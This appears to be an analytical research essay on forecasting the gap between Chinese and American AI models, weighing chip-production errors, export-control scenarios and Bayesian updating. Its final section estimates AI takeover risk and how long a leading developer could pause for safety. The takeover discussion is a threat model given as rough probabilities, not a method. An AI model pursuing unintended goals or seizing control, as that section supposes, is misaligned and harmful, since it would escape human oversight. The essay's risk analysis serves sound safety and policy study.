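This error suggests that the low forecasts have a cause unrelated to China. Forecasters expected American followers such as Google to be further behind than they were, and underrating engineers because of where they live can't explain that. Methods seem to spread between AI companies faster than people expect. Chinese developers have access to many of the same methods but remain months behind, so something else, most likely compute, must account for the rest of their lag.

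### What Chinese developers expected

Chinese developers have often been more pessimistic than outsiders about Chinese AI. At a panel of developers in Beijing in January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20 per cent and called that "already very optimistic". Lin said that American companies put much of their compute into the next generation of models, while Qwen used most of its own just to meet its delivery commitments.

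Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". He thought Chinese teams could copy almost anything within months once someone had shown that it worked. But he doubted whether enough of them would take on unsolved problems, such as long-term memory, and he listed lithography among the obstacles.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), warned at the same event that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep their best models closed. eWeek quotes him as saying that many of those models had not been released. Outsiders can't check claims about unreleased models. For released models, the evidence is mixed: the WeirdML team found a growing gap, while the UK's AI Security Institute found a shrinking one in hacking.

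Inside knowledge didn't prevent the early errors. The estimate of two or three years in the 2023 article came from Chinese researchers, and Tsai ran a company that was building some of China's best models. Insiders may have been too aware of their own difficulties. They also had a reason to stress those difficulties, since the Beijing panel ended with the moderator appealing for more capital and compute.

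### Forecasts that can't be scored yet

| Forecast | Made | Can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Open model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, expected on 15 December 2026 | April 2026 | When testers agree that one exists |
| Chinese model scores at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027 (73 per cent) | 2026 | March 2027 |
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Intelligence Index in February 2027 | July 2026 | February 2027 |
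| Chinese models pass American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 | July 2026 | Late 2027 |
| Lag of three to six months through 2028 | 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Chinese company leads the world in three to five years (20 per cent) | January 2026 | 2029–2031 |

The forecasting group Sentinel made the first two forecasts. Its range for the first ran from May 2026 to May 2028, so almost any outcome would fit it. K3.1 Pro may already have come close to both thresholds. Its ECI would be about 159 if Moonshot has kept to its trend.

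The two Intelligence Index forecasts are scaling01's trend lines, whose prediction depends on the measure. Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI, where American models are improving faster. Scaling01 trusts the ECI result more, partly because developers can train models specifically for the coding and agent tasks that dominate the Intelligence Index. The individual trends also came from the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, whose recent luck may not last. Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in the index since July, so the 2027 prediction may be hard to score.

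Some forecasts are too vague to score. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China would "win" in AI, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). Huang gave no date and did not define winning. He also wanted permission to sell more chips to China.

The forum post *China-AI forecasts*, from the GPT-4 era, argued that China was very unlikely to "mount a meaningful challenge" without political reform, because few middle-income countries become rich and poor rule of law discourages new firms. One commenter replied that China's high technology comes from coastal provinces with 480 million people, where incomes are much higher than the national average. Another predicted that China would match an American breakthrough within about a year, because ideas leak and China could pool its compute. The post did not define "meaningful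 challenge", but K3 is one by most definitions.

### Do chip errors and model errors have a common cause?

Forecasters could have misjudged both chips and models because they underrated Chinese engineers. American Affairs argues that before DeepSeek, too many American observers thought China couldn't make AI breakthroughs on its own, partly because of a myth that Chinese companies only copy. The low forecasts of 2023 and 2024 fit this explanation. But Tsai and the Chinese researchers made the same error, and they probably didn't believe the myth.

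If one prejudice produced both kinds of error, those who underestimated China's chips should also have underestimated its models. Four forecasters or teams took a position on both:

| Forecaster | Chinese chips | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) | Several generations behind: roughly right | Too low |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | China would make 7 nm chips: right | Too low |
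| *AI 2027* (2025) | 12 per cent of world compute: about right | About right |
| McGuire (2025–26) | Huawei's 2025 output: too low by a factor of 2 | About right |

None of the four underestimated both Chinese chips and Chinese models. McGuire's entry for models is weak evidence, since in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations McGuire was relaying the British and American testers' finding that K3 was about six months behind in hacking. Four cases also can't rule out a common prejudice. But people who expect forecasts of Chinese AI to be too low because forecasts of Chinese chips were too low should be able to name someone who made both mistakes for the same reason.

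Overconfidence in the export controls is a better candidate for a shared error. The official estimate of Huawei's output left out foreign parts that had got past the controls. The Foundation for American Innovation says the controls were also one reason people thought Chinese AI was years behind, since they "notionally" cut Chinese companies off from the best chips. In practice, those companies bought, smuggled and rented foreign chips. Toner, Xiao and Ding had pointed out that Chinese researchers could legally rent American chips through Amazon or Microsoft, but they didn't revise their estimate of the lag to account for this.

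Forecasts of both chips and AI models also rely on sources with a stake in the answer, and these usually make China look stronger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology companies Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat when pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, which rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In chips, the inflated estimate of "a few million" Huawei 910Cs helped to justify selling Nvidia's H200s to China. Toner, Xiao and Ding are among the exceptions, since a weak China supported their argument that America could regulate AI without falling behind. A forecaster should consider each source's interests rather than add a fixed allowance for underestimation, which would exaggerate the inflated claims further.

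### Where models differ from chips

A 7 nm chip is a fixed target, while the AI frontier keeps moving. Suppose a forecaster expects Chinese developers to match each American model after 24 months, but they always take seven. They will beat the forecast by 17 months every time, and these repeated surprises may lead the forecaster to conclude that China is about to overtake the United States, even though the lag has not changed. The forecasts that most underestimated China were about how soon its developers would match what Americans had already done. Most of the forecasts that overestimated China said that it had caught up or would lead.

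AI methods also spread more easily than manufacturing skills. Yao estimates that copying a proven method takes a few months, while ASML and its customers needed 8 to 11 years to get from a comparable immersion lithography machine to 7 nm chips. Lin recalls that in 2021 Alibaba's chip team, which needed three years to make a new chip, asked whether models would still be Transformers by then. Lin couldn't say, and regrets not pushing the team harder, since Transformers are still the standard design.

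The record supports this distinction, but it doesn't favour pessimists. Ding expected training methods to be hard to learn from papers, which would have been reasonable for a factory process but was wrong for language models. Someone who inferred slow progress in AI from China's slow progress in lithography would have made the same mistake. The difference between the two fields could shrink if American companies keep more of their methods secret and make distillation harder, or if the next advance is hard for outsiders to work out.

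In principle, models are also easier to measure than chip production, because anyone can test a released model, while outsiders have to infer a factory's yield. Within about a week, government testers contradicted the claim that K3 had caught up, whereas Huawei's 2025 output was still in dispute that December. But tests correct an error only if people look at them and agree on which ones matter. The belief that China was years behind lasted from 2023 until R1, although public benchmarks existed throughout.

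The last difference is that most Chinese models have relied on foreign chips. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three on Chinese ones. Epoch AI predicted in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and badly documented. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its trouble with Huawei's chips fits that prediction.

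Even if a forecast of Chinese chip production was far too low, the unexpected chips could therefore have had only a small effect on the models. Huawei made about 600,000 more Ascends in 2025 than the US Commerce Department had expected. At 0.8 of an H100 each, they would equal at most 480,000 H100s, or about a sixth of the 2.8 million available to Chinese developers. The lag formula implies that Chinese models would eventually be less than a month further behind without them. That difference is too small to notice, and far too small to explain why the gap was months when some people had expected two years.

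### Expect workarounds, not parity

Forecasters of both chips and models went wrong when they assumed that blocking one route would stop China. SMIC made 7 nm chips without EUV machines, and Huawei used slower memory when HBM was scarce. Chinese AI developers rented chips they couldn't buy and trained on the outputs of stronger models. In each case, the forecaster had correctly identified an obstacle but had not considered how capable engineers would get around it. This lesson applies to models as well as chips because it is about how people respond to restrictions.

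Workarounds have not brought China to parity in chips or AI models. SMIC's 7 nm process had poor yields, and Huawei's slower memory made its chip a poor choice for generating text. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing web pages but far behind in research-level mathematics. The Mate 60 phone was a good reason to expect surprises such as R1, but not to accept Axios's claim of parity.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is more optimistic about China. It says that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls, and concludes that denying China compute doesn't preserve a lead. The timing gives this argument some support, but two or three months is a low estimate of the gap. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind at about the same time. China's compute also grew throughout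 the period, partly through smuggling and rental, so the narrowing gap doesn't show what would happen if the controls worked.

### How many independent cases are there?

These comparisons rest on very few independent cases. Ding co-wrote the Foreign Affairs article and gave the interview in the same month, and Fortune's reporter agreed with Tsai. The three low forecasts of 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect one shared opinion, and one model, R1, proved them all wrong. Similarly, all the scored forecasts of July 2026 were reactions to a single model.

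If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, three independent ones would all be too low one time in eight. If the three were one opinion repeated, the chance would be one in two, and the result would be almost no evidence of bias. These forecasts are also well known, so the selective memory that distorts the chip record may distort this record too.

Two conclusions hold up even so, because they don't depend on counting errors or on a theory about forecasters' psychology. The claim that the gap was "at least two years" was wrong by more than the measures of the gap differ from one another, since even private benchmarks put it at no more than ten months. Claims that K3 had erased the American lead were also wrong, because K3 still trailed on the hardest tests of mathematics and hacking.

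The record also provides a simple standard for judging more elaborate forecasts. Someone who had put the lag at seven months every year since 2023 would have been off by at most seven months in 2023 and 2024, and by at most three in mid-2026. Of the sources that gave a figure for the lag, only *AI 2027* and the newsletter Interconnects did about as well or better. The comparison benefits from hindsight, because nobody knew in 2023 that the lag would average seven months. But the rule needs no forecast of Chinese chip production, and anyone who wants to add one should first show that it would have reduced these errors.

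## How should forecasts of US–China AI competition be adjusted?

A forecaster should start from the measured gap between Chinese and American models, then adjust it for chip news only to the extent that the news changes how much compute Chinese developers can use or their odds of catching up. This adjustment is usually less than a month, but American policy can move the forecast by two or three months.

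Forecasts can be adjusted in four steps, illustrated here with the backward-looking gap on 31 December 2027. This gap is the number of months since an American developer first released a model that scored at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as the best Chinese model available to the public on that date. The probabilities below are judgments that illustrate the method, and other forecasters could reasonably choose different ones.

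### Start from the measured gap

On this index, Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The estimates for Kimi K3 in July 2026 were lower, at roughly four to six months. A reasonable starting median is six months, halfway between the long-run average and the midpoint of the K3 estimates. The K3 estimates shouldn't get all the weight, because they depend on one model.

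The starting forecast also needs a range. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to a gap under three months, 40 per cent to three to six months, 30 per cent to six to nine, and 20 per cent to anything longer. A gap under three months would be the smallest yet recorded on this index. A gap over twelve months would mean that at the end of 2027 no Chinese model was better than the best American model of December 2026, which is possible but unlikely.

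Part of this range comes from release timing, not chips. Moonshot's last two major releases were 99 days apart, so forecasts for the day before and the day after such a release could differ by three months.

Percentage gaps in performance are a poor starting point for forecasts. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Extrapolating the fall from May to June would have predicted parity by August, but in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, a state newspaper, 2026) still reported a gap of about 3 per cent, possibly on different tests. Such percentages also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December, a gap of 8 per cent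 corresponded to 93 days.

### Put chip errors through the lag formula

If China has k times as much compute as expected, the American advantage r in the lag formula, 12 × ln r / ln g, shrinks by a factor of k, so the lag falls by 12 × ln k / ln g months. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year (g = 10), having four times the expected Chinese compute shortens the lag by 7.2 months, which is more than the entire starting forecast of six months.

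The US Commerce Department's fourfold error concerned only Huawei's output. If domestic chips make up a share s of Chinese compute and only they exceed the forecast, by a factor of k, total compute rises by a factor of 1 − s + sk. If domestic chips are a quarter of the total and k is 4, total compute rises by a factor of 1.75, and China's lag behind the US falls by 2.9 months.

| Error in the chip forecast | Chinese compute compared with forecast | Change in lag if g = 10 | If g = 50 |
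|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese compute is four times the forecast | 4 times | −7.2 months | −4.3 months |
| Domestic chips, half of the total, are four times the forecast | 2.5 times | −4.8 months | −2.8 months |
| Domestic chips, a quarter of the total, are four times the forecast | 1.75 times | −2.9 months | −1.7 months |
| Domestic chips, a quarter of the total, are twice the forecast | 1.25 times | −1.2 months | −0.7 months |
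| Domestic chips, a quarter of the total, are a quarter of the forecast | 0.81 times | +1.1 months | +0.6 months |

These figures are illustrative. The formula gives the eventual lag, once developers have had time to use the chips, but a chip finished in autumn 2027 can hardly improve a model already on sale that December. The table also exaggerates the effect by assuming that extra domestic chips don't displace imports and that they are as good for training as foreign ones.

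The right share to use for domestic chips is uncertain. ChinaTalk estimated 32 per cent for the end of 2025, and a quarter is a rough downward adjustment because developers use Huawei's chips more for running models than for training them. The share is probably rising. If Chinese developers gained only domestic chips in 2026, those chips now make up about half of their compute, so an error in forecasting them matters more than it used to.

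When domestic chips are only part of developers' total, output at four times the forecast shortens the lag more than output at a quarter of the forecast lengthens it, because in a shortfall developers still have their other chips. But if domestic chips were a quarter of the total, a forecaster who gave each of these errors a 10 per cent chance would lower the expected lag by only 0.2 months. Past errors in chip forecasts therefore give almost no reason to move the centre of the forecast.

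### Ask how likely the surprise was anyway

Some chip surprises add hardly any compute, so the lag formula can't justify adjusting the forecast. They could still be evidence that Chinese engineers in general are better than forecasters think. To weigh that evidence by Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior odds of the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

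In a hypothetical example, Huawei shows a 5 nm AI chip in mid-2027, made without EUV machines and two years earlier than most forecasters expected. Only a few hundred of these chips exist. The outcome counts as "catching up" if the gap at the end of 2027 is under three months, and as "steady lag" otherwise. The starting forecast gives catching up a 10 per cent probability.

Suppose that such a chip had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if China is catching up, and a 40 per cent chance under a steady lag. The two figures are close because SMIC's engineers will try to make better chips whether or not Moonshot's researchers close the gap in models. The new probability of catching up is:

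(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.122

The surprise raises the probability of the catching-up case from 10 to about 12 per cent. If the gap would average two months in that case and seven months under a steady lag, the expected gap falls by about 0.1 months, or three days.

Evidence about models can be much stronger. Suppose a Chinese model comes within a month of the best American one on private tests. If this result has a 40 per cent chance when China is catching up and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is four instead of 1.25. The probability that China is catching up then rises from 10 to 31 per cent, and the expected gap falls by about a month.

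The 5 nm chip deserves that much weight only if it would have been very unlikely under a steady lag. That is hard to argue, because since 2023 Huawei has sold a phone with a 7 nm chip and made four times as many AI chips as American officials expected, while Chinese models have stayed months behind on the ECI.

News coverage weakens the evidence further. Suppose the chance of a reported Chinese chip breakthrough in any month is 30 per cent if China is catching up and 20 per cent if it isn't. Over a year, the chance of at least one such report is 99 per cent if China is catching up and 93 per cent if it isn't. Learning only that there was at least one would therefore raise the probability of catching up from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The number of breakthroughs is more informative, if the forecaster counts each one only once. Treating three articles about the same 5 nm chip as independent evidence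 would raise the probability to 18 per cent instead of 12.

### Forecast each policy separately

Chinese developers' compute at the end of 2027 depends heavily on American policy, so it helps to forecast it separately for three cases. In the looser case, officials drop the November 2026 rule on rented chips or grant most licences. In the unchanged case, the rule stays, officials approve some applications and some companies evade the rule. In the tighter case, officials refuse most licences and act against smuggling, and Congress also restricts chipmaking tools.

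The forecast should change even if policy does not. Nearly all the evidence behind the six-month starting median comes from years when Chinese developers could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, so it fits the looser case best. Rhodium Group's forecasts of the American lead in compute in 2027 range from 7:1 with cloud rental to 12:1 under strict controls. Under the lag formula, that difference adds 1.7 months if g = 50 and 2.8 months if g = 10. A median of about eight and a half months is therefore reasonable if controls tighten, and seven months if policy is unchanged.

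| Policy | Weight | Under 3 months | 3–6 months | 6–9 months | Over 9 months | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 20% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 6 months |
| Unchanged | 50% | 6% | 32% | 36% | 26% | 7 months |
| Tighter | 30% | 4% | 20% | 32% | 44% | About 8.5 months |
| Weighted forecast | | 6% | 30% | 34% | 30% | About 7 months |

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure, a gap of up to nine months, and attributes the threat partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is close to the middle of the tighter case, but it would be too low as an upper limit because the gap has previously reached 14 months.

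Controls on chipmaking tools would have less effect by 2027 than controls on chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* recommends servicing restrictions like those in the MATCH Act and a presumption that governments will refuse all exports of lithography machines to China. Suppose Chinese factories would otherwise add 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about as many as in 2026, and these measures halved that number. If developers had about 5 million in total without the measures, the lag would eventually grow by 0.6 months at g = 10. Tool controls would have most of their effect later, as factories failed to expand.

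The weights are the most subjective part of the forecast, but they are easy to change. If Congress passed strict controls and the forecaster changed the weights to 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the chance of a gap longer than nine months would rise from 30 to 36 per cent, and the median gap would rise by only about half a month.

Policy also responds to Chinese progress, which can make export controls look less effective than they are. If American officials tighten them whenever a Chinese model does unusually well, tight controls and small gaps between American and Chinese models will tend to occur together even if the controls work.

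### When to shift the centre and when to widen the range

A forecaster should shift the centre of a forecast when there is still a reason to expect errors in one direction. For example, any estimate of Chinese compute that leaves out rented chips will be too low for as long as companies can rent them. If the errors could go either way, or conditions are new, widening the range is better.

Widening the starting forecast by moving five percentage points from each of the two middle ranges to the nearest outer one raises the probability of a gap under three months from 10 to 15 per cent and leaves the median at six months. Shortening every possible gap by one month instead would raise that probability to about 23 per cent, if the outcomes between three and six months are evenly spread. A rule that "China always beats expectations" would shift the whole forecast in this second way, so it needs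 much better evidence than a record with errors in both directions.

The starting range already reflects past chip surprises, because they happened during the years in which Epoch AI measured the gap. Widening the range for those surprises would count them twice. The restriction on rented chips is a better reason to widen it, since nobody has yet observed how Chinese developers perform without them.

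### The wording of the question

Forecasts about Chinese chips that seem to disagree often answer different questions. The table compares several forecasts about lithography. Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts, and its figures date from around September 2025. The RAND figures are from November 2024.

| Event | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| China makes EUV equipment domestically | Metaculus | Median June 2027 |
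| A Chinese factory uses EUV in volume production before 2033 | Metaculus | 90% |
| A factory anywhere uses a Chinese immersion DUV machine in volume production before 2028 | Metaculus | 80% |
| China produces EUV machines that can process at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030 | RAND crowd | 45% |
| Chinese EUV machines enter large-scale commercial use at 5 nm | AI Futures Project | 2037–2044 |

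The answer to the Metaculus question with the 2027 median depends on what "fully functional" means, and AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might qualify many years before machines suitable for mass production. A forecaster could therefore agree with both the 2027 date and the range of 2037 to 2044. The 90 per cent forecast is harder to reconcile with that range, unless the factory could use foreign machines. Older surveys have similar problems. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. "Internationally competitive" could mean anything from making good machines to exporting them in large numbers.

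Forecasts about AI models should also specify which event they use to measure the gap. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 days longer at its public download than at its first release to customers, and using the first demonstration inside a company would give a third figure. The gap in large-scale deployment could be much longer, because a model's score doesn't show how many users its developer can serve.

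For the 2027 example, "publicly available" should therefore mean that an ordinary customer can use the model, whether or not anyone can download it. The forecaster should also name the index and its version in advance. Otherwise a change in the index's tests could affect the answer more than any plausible surprise about chips would.

### Experts against a crowd

RAND has tested whether experts or a crowd make better forecasts of Chinese lithography. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, helped write two questions for the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, and planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's analysts. Both questions opened on 22 October 2024 and closed at the end of November.

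One question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), had a deadline of 1 January 2026. It excluded prototypes and required machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half as many as ASML's latest model. The crowd's final probability was 37 per cent. The other question, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), required 90 wafers an hour before 2030, and the crowd gave it a probability of 45 per cent.

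RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares this crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts typically give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the study (2026), both groups identified similar influences on China's progress, and the panel was slightly more accurate. The panel put more emphasis on how little time China had.

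That result is weak evidence in favour of experts. When RAND published the study in May 2026, only the DUV deadline had passed, so forecasts could be compared with only one actual outcome. China almost certainly missed that deadline. The first reports that it had begun making immersion DUV machines in small numbers came in July 2026 and gave no figure for wafers per hour. When an event doesn't happen, the group that gave it the lower probability scores better, even if that group is too pessimistic about everything.

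The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. On the DUV question, the crowd's final forecast was 37 per cent for something that didn't happen, which scores 0.37², or about 0.14. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the crowd's probability in early November as 25 per cent, which would have scored about 0.06. The crowd became less accurate as the question stayed open, though a single forecast of 37 per cent isn't necessarily a mistake when the event doesn't happen.

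The design may also have put the crowd at a disadvantage. The platform did not score either question, so participants had less reason to work hard on them. The platform's best forecasters might have done better. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that a selected group of 50 consistently beat the wider crowd that year. The EUV question could eventually provide a second test, but the crowd can no longer update its 45 per cent forecast, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed and its archive does not accept new forecasts. AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks any forecast of commercial-scale EUV in the 2020s needs strong justification.

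The study therefore doesn't settle whether to ask experts or a crowd about Chinese AI. A forecaster can ask both, but should record their probabilities before they discuss the question, and then score those probabilities on many events.

### Six indicators

CSET's *Future Indices* recommends making broad geopolitical scenarios easier to test by connecting them to quantities forecasters can predict. The following six indicators are worth watching for the 2027 gap. The adjustment sizes are rough and apply to the weighted median of about seven months.

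| Indicator | Change in the forecast gap at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Two Chinese releases in a row come within two months of the frontier on private tests | 1–2 months shorter |
| No Chinese model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro by the end of June 2027 | About 2 months longer |
| American officials grant most licences for rented chips, or refuse most of them | About 1 month shorter, or 1 month longer |
| China's government admits the 600,000 Nvidia H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong | Up to 0.7 months shorter |
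| Huawei makes twice as much compute in 2027 as expected | Up to 1 month shorter |
| SMIC makes chips in volume with Chinese DUV machines | No change, but more Chinese compute in the 2030s |

The model tests come first because they measure the gap directly. Converting a chip indicator into months requires several further assumptions. The H200 figure, for example, comes from adding 600,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese stock of 3.9 million and applying the lag formula to the increase. It assumes that developers would get the chips early enough in 2027 to train with them.

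Lithography news is the easiest to overrate. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes how ASML lost about $44 billion in market value after a report in July 2026 that China planned to make around five immersion DUV machines that year and 20 in 2027. ASML deploys about 130 a year. The Chinese machines were meant for testing on production lines, and many of their critical parts still came from Japan. Even if all 20 arrive on time, they will have almost no effect on AI models in 2027.

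Chinese lithography machines could still change forecasts for the 2030s. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers with published yields and speeds, deliveries of close to the planned 20 machines, and a first wafer exposed by the Chinese EUV prototype. AI Futures Project gives most weight to whether chipmakers adopt the machines and advises giving little to one-off announcements. If SMIC used large numbers of the machines for 7 nm chips by 2030, a forecaster who expected this in the mid-2030s should bring the date forward by about five years, while a press release about a new machine might justify a shift of a few months.

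Forecasters shouldn't simply add up the changes in the table. If American officials refuse Moonshot's licences and its next model is then late, the refusal will have partly caused the delay. A forecaster who had already added a month for the refusal should add less than the full two months for the delay.

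## What follows for forecasts of AI risk?

Surprises about Chinese chips should hardly change a forecast of when the first AI system with a given dangerous capability appears, because an American developer will probably build it. They should mainly change forecasts of how soon a Chinese developer builds an equivalent. The time between those two dates matters for safety because it limits how long American developers could slow down without losing their lead.

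Suppose an American company will automate AI research in December 2027 and a Chinese company will do so in December 2028. If Chinese factories make far more chips than expected and this brings the Chinese date forward by three months, AI research is still first automated in December 2027, but the American lead shrinks from twelve months to nine. The extra chips would directly change the date of first automation only if they sped up the Chinese company by more than a year.

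Chinese progress could have indirect effects if American companies respond to a stronger rival by testing less and releasing sooner, or if they adopt methods that Chinese developers publish. But news about American research can move the first date much further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

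They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on one American company was their biggest reason for moving the date up by about a year.

The two dates also matter for different risks. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do harm as soon as the first such system exists. Misuse becomes more likely as more governments and people get access.

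### How long could the leader pause?

If American developers stopped improving their models, their lead would last as long as Chinese developers needed to catch up, a period called the forward-looking gap. If the lead is seven months and Chinese developers match the Americans' earlier pace, American developers could pause for at most seven months without losing their lead.

Slowing down instead of stopping wouldn't give the leader any more extra time. At half speed, it would stay ahead for 14 months but make seven months' worth of progress, so it would still gain only seven months. The leader can choose when to use them, though, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is most valuable late in the automation of AI research, when the risks are greater and AI systems can do more of the safety work.

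Seven months may be too low an estimate of how long China would need to catch up after a complete American halt, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil and fewer American methods to copy. AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. But in the one recent case, Moonshot may have matched Claude Mythos Preview in six and a half months, when scaling01 had projected that Chinese developers would need about 11. Moonshot still had American models to learn from, so the case doesn't show how fast it would have progressed without them.

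To illustrate how much a year of caution might reduce risk, AI Futures Project supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict risk limits reduce this to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. If a year of extra time accounts for the whole 35-point reduction, each month lowers the risk by about three percentage points on average.

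That gives a rough way to convert chip surprises into risk. Suppose Huawei makes twice as much compute in 2027 as expected, which shortens the lag by up to a month. The risk rises by up to three percentage points if American developers would have spent that month on safety, and not at all if they would have raced anyway. If the chance that they would have spent it on safety is 25 per cent, the risk rises by at most 0.7 points. Allowing for large errors in both directions shortens the expected lag by only about 0.2 months, which adds less than 0.2 points. Other forecasters may find 75 per cent far too high, which would make these effects smaller still.

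Extra time reduces risk only if developers use it to make their systems safer. The 40 per cent figure comes with a limit on risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. If all three were at that limit for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 per cent (1 − 0.99^54). If caution extended the period to 30 months and the monthly risk stayed the same, the total would rise to about 60 per cent. Each company's monthly risk would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent to keep the total at 42 per cent.

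### What if the two sides change pace?

AI that speeds up research would lengthen the leader's lead if the follower didn't have it. Suppose two developers have been progressing at the same pace, seven months apart, and the leader then becomes 1.7 times as fast. After a year, the follower would need 15.4 months at its own pace to reach the leader's level. The usual measure of the gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, would have grown only to about nine months. It would therefore understate how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up by about six months.

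But if the follower then also became 1.7 times as fast, it would need only nine months. Such a speedup is plausible because Chinese developers can use the same kind of AI. According to Anthropic, they already use American models in their own research.

Theft could end America's lead in model quality almost at once. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's parameters. Suppose the lead is twelve months without theft and one month with it. At a 30 per cent chance of theft, the expected lead is 8.7 months. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent adds 2.2 months, more than most chip surprises in 2027 could take away. American developers could therefore have a larger lead if they slowed down while improving their security.

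After a theft, Chinese chip production would matter more than it does now, because both countries would have the same model and compute would determine how many copies each could run. A twofold error in forecasting Chinese compute would cause a twofold error in the forecast number of Chinese AI workers, whereas the same error now shifts the forecast lag by only a few months.

Chinese compute also affects how strictly the United States could regulate its own companies. In one of AI Futures Project's proposals, companies would use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. This would leave 5 per cent for improving capabilities, and the safety research might help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would. A company with ten times its Chinese rival's compute would then be putting the equivalent of about all the rival's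 compute into capabilities. If the rival turned out to have twice the expected compute, the government might have to relax the limits sooner.

If both governments agreed to slow down, the size of the lead would limit the slowdown much less. AI Futures Project estimates that American restrictions alone could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. In *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the agreement as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors.

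Chip forecasts would still matter under such an agreement, but for a different reason. Inspectors would need to know how many chips each country had, including any it hid. The United States can estimate how many Nvidia chips have reached China from sales records and smuggling cases. It would probably have more trouble counting chips that Chinese factories made with Chinese machines.

### Arrival in 2027, 2030 or 2035

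The later powerful AI arrives, the more Chinese chipmaking matters. If Chinese chip output exceeded the forecast by 30 per cent after one year and the excess compounded at that rate, output would be 2.9 times the forecast after four years and 10.6 times after nine. The table applies the lag formula to these errors, assuming that domestic chips supply half of Chinese developers' compute and that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 10 to 50 each year.

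| Arrival | American advantage in compute | Likely lag | How much the error shortens the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 12 times | 6 to 9 months | 0.4 to 0.7 months |
| 2030 | 3 to 17 times | 2 to 11 months | 2 to 3.4 months |
| 2035 | No reliable forecast | Either country could lead | 5 to 9 months |

Rhodium Group forecast the compute advantages for 2027 and 2030. The lags start from six months at a sevenfold advantage and change with the compute ratio. They are backward-looking gaps, so the time available for a pause could be longer than the lags.

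Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If AI that powerful arrives in 2027, Chinese chip factories will have almost no time to affect the outcome. Chips that Huawei finishes late in 2027 could at most help run a rival system in 2028.

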